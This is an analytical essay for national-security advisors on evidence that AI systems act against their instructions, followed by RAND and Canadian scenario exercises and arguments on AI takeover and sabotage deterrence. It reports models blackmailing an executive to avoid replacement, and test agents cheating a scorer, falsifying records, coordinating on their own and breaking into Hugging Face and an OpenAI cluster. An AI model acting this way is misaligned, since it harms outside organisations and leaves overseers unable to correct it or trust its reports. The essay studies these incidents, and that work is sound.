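Tests show what an AI system can do when researchers ask it to attack something. An advisor judging intent would also want to know whether AI systems attack when nobody has asked them to, or when their instructions forbid it. Until 2026, almost all the evidence on this came from staged experiments, but it now includes break-ins at real organisations.

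### Blackmail in the laboratory

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional firm, where it came across information that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

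Amodei describes two experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. In the other, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on exercises where it could. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a bad person. The destructive behavior stopped when the researchers told it that cheating was welcome.

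Critics object that experiments like these entrap the model. The blackmail scenario gave the model a threat, a secret and very little time, and left it few other ways to protect itself. Language models learn from enormous numbers of stories, and a thriller character who learned such a secret would predictably use it, so on this view the model was completing a story that the researchers had begun. A month later, researchers at AISI compared work on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

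Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards. He points out that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This is a good reason to think staged experiments are relevant, but an advisor can't use it to estimate how often such behaviour would occur outside them. A rate of 96% in a scenario built to produce blackmail is almost no help with that estimate.

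The artificial setting may also have made the models behave better. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Amodei mentions another experiment, in which a model became more misaligned after researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it.

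### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could hack, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text. Many of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

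The most detailed account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. It reports that agents stuck on impossible exercises found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

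Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could read why the agents joined in. Most already had the hidden text, which they had obtained by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find private data that showed how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually check which flaw an agent had used.

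The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But these concerns rarely changed what the group did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

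The investigators found that about 7% of the agents whose records they read had falsified some entries. These falsifications were small experiments. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people.

### Agreement among copies

Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They acted more uniformly than 500 human strangers would if they discovered a burglary in progress.

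One of the more hopeful replies to Amodei is that many AI systems could keep each other in check, as people do. He answers that AI systems share training methods and may therefore fail in the same way at the same time. The July attack supports his answer, at least for copies of one model, because the agents that objected mostly only withdrew, and the attack continued without them.

The group also achieved things that a lone agent could not. Some agents gave up their chance of passing their own exercise so that others could learn from the result. One agent acted as a manager and sent out hundreds of assignments. This was an early, rather chaotic example of the cooperation that Amodei expects from millions of copies. The agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

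### The damage and how the attack ended

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained complete control of one. OpenAI says they obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Such tampering could have done far more harm, since many other organisations build products on them.

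Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with the help of its own AI systems, and had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. Many of the agents had stopped the day before, when their test runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI's staff found the agents only after an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

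Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the attack to the police and announced it publicly without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the victim had been a defence ministry, its officials might well have spent those days suspecting a foreign government, so an attack with no hostile state behind it could still set off a crisis between states.

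Several limits reduce how much the investigation can establish. The outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question the research model. Because the records were so long, they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it sometimes adopted the agents' point of view and may have made their motives look better than they were. They also agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what an advisor would most want to know.

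### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a company would expect dozens of such events in every million agent runs, but most work is presumably much less risky than a hacking test.

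Human error played a larger part in these breaches than in the Hugging Face incident. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets inside a closed environment. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left them connected to the internet. A model that believes a target is part of an exercise is in roughly the position of a soldier whose commander has mistakenly issued live ammunition for a drill.

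*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that their targets were real. Misconfiguration therefore cannot fully explain the breaches. How a model responds to such evidence depends partly on the model, and developers can presumably shape that response through training.

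State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, which went back to April. Anthropic told the organisations, suspended its cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude, and news emerged of an OpenAI breach involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That portal is a more sensitive target than a store of test data. However, the number of disclosures depends on how hard companies look as well as on how often their systems misbehave. Anthropic found three cases within about ten days of starting to search.

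### Whether an AI can have hostile intent

Analysts can judge an AI's intent as they judge a foreign leader's, from its words and actions. They don't need to settle whether it is conscious, because they only want to predict its behaviour. In this limited sense, the agents at Hugging Face had intentions. They pursued an aim for days, tried other routes when one failed, and usually acted as their written reasoning implied.

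Overreach in pursuit of a task explains the attack better than hostility does. There is no sign that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face, and one decided against restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account and had less reason than OpenAI to be generous, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Criminal law in many countries distinguishes between people who want to cause harm, people who know that what they are doing is wrong but want something else, and people who ignore an obvious risk. The agents most resemble the second group, which includes a trespasser who knows he has no permission.

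The agents' written reasoning may not show what drove their actions. A model can write that something is unethical because people write such things in similar situations, and the words may have no effect on what it does next. The agents acted against the ethical concerns they wrote down, which is some evidence for this. But the same doubt applies to the innocent explanations they gave, so it isn't a reason to consider them safer.

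The blackmail experiments come closer to hostility, because the models deliberately threatened a person. Nothing about how language models work seems to prevent one from aiming to harm someone, especially if a person trains or instructs it to. No published investigation of a real incident has yet found a model that did so of its own accord.

The absence of malice is only partly reassuring. Amodei's argument depends on destructive behaviour rather than hatred, and an agent that attacks whoever stands between it and a good score can be destructive enough. But overreach is easier to correct than a state's hostility. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

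The attack is also relevant to the argument about entrapment, because ExploitGym's impossible exercises and OpenAI's lax controls together worked as a trap, although ExploitGym's designers did not build it to tempt models into crime. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI recognised the trap only in retrospect, as Amodei had warned developers would.

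### People who use AI to attack

When a person directs the attack, an advisor would mainly ask how much the AI added.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It said that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each operation. It noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the following ten days it closed the accounts involved and informed the victims and the authorities.

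Several specialists doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic claimed. The company did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said that the methods were standard and that existing products could detect them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain regulation that would suit it. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its successes, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

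Anthropic was well placed to know what its own model had done, and LeCun's suspicion about the company's motives doesn't show that its account is false. But the missing evidence means that outsiders have to take the figure of 80–90% on trust. Even if the figure is exact, the AI did not necessarily do that share of what mattered, since people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. RAND's test in the spring of 2026, in which Claude Code solved every simulated attack it faced with little human help, has made it easier to believe that an agent could carry out most of an intrusion.

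A state intelligence service could have spied on these organisations without AI, but AI probably let it pursue more of them with the same staff. An extortion case that Anthropic described in August 2025 is closer to Amodei's worry about individuals. One criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Such a series of attacks might previously have required several specialists.

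### How serious the damage was

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so the natural comparison is with earlier cyberattacks, several of which did much more damage without modern AI.

| Event | Who or what caused it | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A student's experiment that spread faster than he intended | About 6,000 computers affected, perhaps a tenth of the internet |
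| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Probably the United States and Israel | About 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges destroyed |
| Theft from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015 | Probably Chinese state hackers | Personal records of over 21 million people stolen, many from security-clearance files |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, according to the American and British governments | More than 200,000 computers affected, and about 19,000 hospital appointments cancelled in England |
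| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI agents under test | Limited private data and credentials taken, and dozens of servers compromised |

The theft from the Office of Personnel Management helped a rival power identify American officials with access to secrets. AI agents are not known to have taken anything nearly as valuable in 2026. The damage is negligible compared with the wars, arsenals and pandemics of the past century.

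The Morris worm of 1988 is the closest parallel to the attack on Hugging Face, because its author was experimenting and did not mean to disable anything. The worm did little lasting harm, but it showed that one program could disrupt much of the internet, and later attackers used the same kind of program deliberately. An advisor who judged the threat by the worm's damage would have failed to anticipate this later use, although a prediction of national catastrophe within a few years would also have been wrong.

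### Loss of control or poor security

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary negligence. In late May, staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had a system that read its models' reasoning and raised alarms, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

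If this explanation is complete, the incident was an industrial accident, and the remedy is better management. Anthropic's three breaches fit this explanation even more easily. A government could handle such failures through inspections, liability and fines, as it does with chemical plants.

Other facts fit this reading less well. While repairing the service that the agents were abusing, OpenAI's security team wiped the message board without knowing its significance, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Nobody designed the agents' collaboration. OpenAI thinks that models learned in training to work together on shared tasks, then began cooperating with agents that had different tasks. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI agency, thinks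 that the attack unfolded much as an attempted takeover would. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Strictly speaking, people did not lose control. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model once it understood what was happening. But OpenAI did not notice the attack until eleven days after the message board reappeared, so it could not stop it sooner, and agents that work much faster than people can do a lot in that time.

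The two readings are compatible. Poor security allowed the agents to reach Hugging Face, but a badly configured network doesn't normally lead a company's software to break into another company. OpenAI needed monitoring and strong isolation because its models were prone to go beyond their task and capable of doing so. Either explanation can serve a developer's interests, since stressing the danger advertises how powerful its models are and blaming a faulty setup makes the problem sound easy to fix. The companies' interests therefore do little to settle which cause deserves more weight.

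Better monitoring would probably have stopped the July attack, largely because the agents wrote down what they were planning. The investigators noticed that the agents hardly tried to disguise their reasoning, even while working out how to falsify the record of their actions. A more capable model that had learned to disguise both its reasoning and its actions would be much harder to catch, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about how soon developers might face one.

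## Strategic studies and simulated crisis meetings

Amodei asked his readers to imagine a national security advisor's report. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, have written something similar. They have also simulated the meeting that would follow, with analysts and current and former officials playing cabinet members. Most of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a slightly lower standard than Amodei's "powerful AI", which must outperform Nobel Prize winners.

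### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre worked at the Pentagon for more than a decade before taking charge of RAND's research on global risks. In February 2025, he and Joel Predd, a RAND engineer, published a paper on what AGI would mean for American security. A month later he summarised it for a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones, then described five problems that AGI would create.

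One threat Mitre sees from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate with one of its own. He also expects broader shifts in national power. AGI could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether a few precise weapons beat a large number of cheaper ones. He thinks, based on the history of military innovation, that how well a country adopts a technology matters more than whether it makes the breakthrough first.

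Non-experts could use AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon, although Mitre accepts that knowing how to build one is not the same as building it. An AGI could also become autonomous enough to count as an independent actor in world affairs, and might resist attempts to switch it off. The race to build AGI could itself cause a war if leaders misjudge what a rival's system can do.

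| RAND's problem | Closest of Amodei's worries |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Seizure of power by a state or company |
| Shifts in national power | Seizure of power, and partly economic disruption |
| Non-experts making weapons of mass destruction | Mass killing by terrorists and individuals |
| Artificial entities with agency | AI that pursues aims of its own |
| Instability during the race | None |
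| None | Indirect effects of very fast progress |

The two lists overlap a lot but are not independent. Mitre told RAND in an interview that many technologists at the forefront of AI expect AGI soon, and that he takes this view seriously but does not know whether it is right. According to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an account of a talk he gave that June, he compared AGI to a team of geniuses, much as Amodei had in 2024.

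Amodei does not list instability as a separate worry, perhaps because he imagines a single new country with no rival of the same kind. He also fears a takeover by an American president or company, which Mitre does not discuss. Mitre was advising the American government about threats to the United States, and officials do not usually count themselves among those threats.

Mitre's claim is also weaker than Amodei's. Mitre argues only that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be serious enough for the government to plan for it. He does not rank AGI against other threats or estimate when it will arrive. In his June talk, he said that no wonder weapon yet existed. The cyber tests of 2026 showed that one was closer, but they used small, undefended networks.

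### Why the problems conflict

Mitre thinks a government could easily make one of these problems worse by solving another. Some people want the United States to start a new Manhattan Project to build AGI first. This would make sense if the only danger were a rival getting ahead, but it could lead China to race harder, which would increase instability. Others want a moratorium until developers are sure they can control AGI. That would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, but China or another country might use the time to take the lead and turn the technology into a weapon.

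A government that kept its best models secret would make them harder for terrorists to steal, but rivals would have to guess what it had and might overestimate it. If it shared them widely so that hospitals and banks could defend themselves, more criminals would probably get access too.

The conflict between these aims makes AI different from some older threats. A country facing a rearming neighbour can usually make itself safer by becoming stronger, as Nitze's group assumed in 1950. But a country that strengthens its AI may become safer from rivals and more at risk from its own systems. Nuclear weapons created a milder version of this dilemma, since a larger arsenal deterred attack but made accidents more likely.

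Mitre therefore recommends steps that would help whatever happens. He wants officials to understand the technology, military staff to experiment with the best models, and the government to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese lead.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test whether officials have such plans. Most of them simulate the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which the most senior security officials agree on what to recommend to the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor, and 10 to 16 players take the other roles. In a two-hour session, they hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and discuss how to respond. They then learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October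 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The scenario closest to Amodei's fears is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. The scenario begins after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

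In all four sessions, the players tried to work out who had attacked, because they wanted to respond very differently to different attackers. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against places such as Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They thought doing both would be very difficult. They also feared more attacks and worried that China or another state would exploit the confusion.

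The players found it easier to agree on measures that would help whoever was responsible. These included defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted the government to prepare several things in advance:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace its origin, probably with help from AI companies
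- arrangements with manufacturers for shutting down particular machines without shutting down everything
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

Many players doubted that the United States could respond effectively with what it has today. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they do in the scenario.

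All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Amodei thinks the advisor should first ask what the new country wants, but these players had no way to find out.

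### Two more scenarios

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which players responded to a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support. The players disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage, and much of their advice depended on their view of this. Those who thought it would wanted a faster and more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

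They also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. Verifying such claims is a basic difficulty in assessing the threat from AGI. Officials may not know whether a developer has what it claims, even when the developer is American and wants to cooperate.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. The players disagreed about whether AI transforms the biological threat or only increases an existing one, and whether the government should restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. ThinkTankWeekly's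 summary of the report (2026) adds that containing such AI capabilities looked infeasible, so players preferred to invest in resilience, including medical countermeasures.

European players faced some of the same difficulties. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and that governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

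### What an exercise can show

An exercise can show how experienced people reason about an unfamiliar crisis and which options they want but don't have. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted ways to shut down selected machines and to counterattack, which suggests that these are gaps in the government's preparations. The attack on Hugging Face has since supported the players' concern about attribution, because the company did not know at first who was responsible.

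An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is. RAND's analysts wrote the rogue AI agents' attack on Los Angeles into the scenario, and the players had to accept it. The scenario is set in late 2025 and early 2026, and nothing like it happened then. The organisers weren't trying to predict events, so this isn't a flaw in the exercise, but it also means that repeating the exercise would add no evidence that AI agents will take over factories.

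The mix of players also limits the findings. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in one session were junior analysts. RAND chose many of the officials because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the danger more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Donors who support work on AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, also partly fund the project. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

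There is still a good argument for practising extreme cases. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that policymakers often foresee a trend but fail to plan for its most difficult consequences, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. Little is usually lost if a plan goes unused. But officials who spend years rehearsing the worst case may start to expect it.

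### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what AI could mean for national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

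In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the organisers built the scenarios by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The most advanced AI in the scenarios is superintelligence, and the paper borrows Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses for the fastest path to it.

| Scenario for 2030 | AI and its controllers | Main danger |
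|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's AI, and easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI short of AGI, mostly under its users' control | Economic disruption, and gradual loss of human influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A very fast and destructive war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
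| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | The end of humanity |

In these scenarios, superintelligence remains dangerous even if people solve the technical problem of making it obey, because they still have to decide whom it should obey. Several equally strong owners might fight each other, or a single owner might dominate everyone.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should start preparing for the whole range of scenarios, including one in which someone builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. Their strongest recommendation is to prevent anyone in the world from developing either until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate and qualified process. Rival powers, including the United States and China, would have to agree to this.

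A government's central office helped to run the workshop, a day-long discussion of global tyranny and human extinction. That is notable, but the workshop is better evidence of what officials were willing to discuss than of what they believed. The organisers wrote the scenarios and sent them to participants beforehand, and the final report doesn't match every participant's views.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

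RAND tested the most extreme of these outcomes in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, and his colleagues started with the hypothesis that AI could not, because people are too numerous, widespread and adaptable. They then tried to disprove it by looking for a way AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate.

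They judged nuclear war the least plausible of the three. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Killing everyone would take far more weapons than exist.

Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, more than enough to continue the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore need a pathogen, or more likely several, that killed nearly everyone they infected. It would also have to spread the pathogens everywhere quickly and then find the communities that had isolated themselves.

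The third route is to manufacture gases that trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide. Enough of them would make the planet too hot for people. The Sociable quotes the researchers calling this "a true extinction threat" but acknowledging that it is unclear how AI would help. An AI that tried it would have to run factories on a huge scale and hide what they were making. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change as an unlikely route to extinction, which is true of warming from ordinary pollution but not of a deliberate campaign with these gases.

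All three routes would require an AI that intends to kill everyone, since the researchers thought extinction implausible as a side effect of something else. The AI would also need to control the relevant weapons or factories, deceive people or win their help, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. These conditions give governments several chances to intervene and some signs to watch for.

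The study is reassuring about extinction but much less so about national security. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, at least ten times as many as the Second World War, without coming close to extinction. Amodei's claim that AI could be the worst threat in a century does not depend on extinction being possible. The study covers only routes that human researchers thought of. An AI much more capable than they are might find another, though it is hard to give that possibility much weight when nobody can describe the method.

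### Seizure of power by one actor

A tyrant with a single controllable superintelligence would want people alive and obedient. Such a ruler would not need to destroy an enemy or defeat a country's army, because a leader or company might already control the AI on which the army and government depended. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore want safeguards within companies, within countries and between countries. Those within companies would prevent a chief executive and a few allies from taking control of the systems, and those within countries would restrain any one political or military leader.

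None of the scenarios in RAND's three exercises above has this kind of plot, partly because the players' job is to advise the president, and they could hardly play out a crisis in which the president was the danger. Analysts have rehearsed rogue AI, pandemics and a Chinese breakthrough in some detail, but they have published much less about how officials would respond if their own government misused AI.

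Competition between developers gives some protection against a seizure of power, because if four companies have similar models, none can easily dominate the others. But it also makes the Ottawa group's Hypercompetition scenario more likely and gives each company a reason to spend less time on safety. A government that merged the companies into one national project would slow the race at home but concentrate power in itself.

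### The balance between states

People disagree about how AGI would change the balance of power between the United States and China. A 2025 RAND report describes eight possible futures. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised, and US rivals, especially China, gain power. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI because of a large AI malfunction. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, looks at the choices governments would face at each stage, from neither country having AGI to both having it. It advises the United States to prepare to compete with China and to cooperate where possible.

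AI could shift power without any new weapon. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security leaders for OpenAI, also consider AI's effects on the resources behind national power and on how well governments understand events (*AI and International Security*, 2026). A country whose officials could follow a crisis more accurately than its rival's would have an advantage even if both had the same missiles.

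*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the most alarming account. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale. They argue that AI agents turn money into labour, so a country's economic strength could come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. They also distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with what they call subnuclear dominance could defeat its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a country with a strategic monopoly would not have to fear even those.

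A strategic monopoly would require a way to neutralise nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile shield work. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks such fears are probably exaggerated. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even AGI could not guarantee that a first strike would destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker could not test the plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from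 networks or deliver bombs by other means. An error of 1% could lead to the destruction of several of the attacker's cities.

Fearon's argument is strong because an attacker would have to be nearly perfect to deny the defender the few surviving weapons it needs. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine social cohesion. If he is right, a rival with AGI could make a nuclear-armed country poorer and weaker but could not safely conquer it, and the worst danger would come from terrorists rather than a rival state. His argument would be less convincing if a superintelligence could persuade or bribe the people who control the weapons, since decoys would not prevent that.

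### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. The rival could use a superintelligence it controls to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. Other states might therefore try to stop the project before it finishes.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so no state should think it worthwhile. Rivals might secretly corrupt a model's training, attack a data center's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. They believe this standoff already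 exists in an early form. Their strategy combines deterrence with measures to keep powerful AI from terrorists and to strengthen a country's own economy and chip production.

To see when the threat would be credible, suppose that a state gives a rival's project a probability q of ending in a monopoly, which would cost the state a loss of L. Sabotage would prevent that outcome with probability s, and would cost the state an average of C, including retaliation and the risk of war. The state gains from sabotage only if

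s × q × L > C

For example, if q is 10% and s is 50%, the monopoly would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the expected harm from attacking. If the attack only delays the project by a year, s is lower and the case for attacking is weaker. A rival that knows this will take the threat seriously only if it believes the condition holds.

### Detection

A state has to estimate q from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data center but can't show what its computers are training. Spies could learn more, particularly because AI companies protect their secrets less well than nuclear laboratories do. Even good intelligence might not be enough, though. The players in Two Moonshots struggled to judge a claim by an American company that wanted their help, and OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing.

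Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections would also be difficult. Military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors would need access to secrets that no state wants to reveal. Traditional arms control therefore suits AI badly. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or verifiable marks. This might help control weapons, but a general-purpose superintelligence could be dangerous even without a military version.

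Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous because states are unsure what their rivals have. She therefore argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, repeated sabotage could do harm by prolonging the uncertainty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argues instead that speed is the problem because it leads developers to neglect safety. On his view, the delay caused by sabotage might be welcome, but states that believe a rival is about to neutralise their weapons may feel compelled to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on an open race, but competitors who fear sabotage would have good reason to hide their progress.

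### Red lines

AI improves in many small steps, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion. A state might threaten to act when a rival's AI begins to improve itself, but AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, and no state has attacked the company's data centers. A developer could approach superintelligence through a series of improvements that would each seem too minor to justify an attack.

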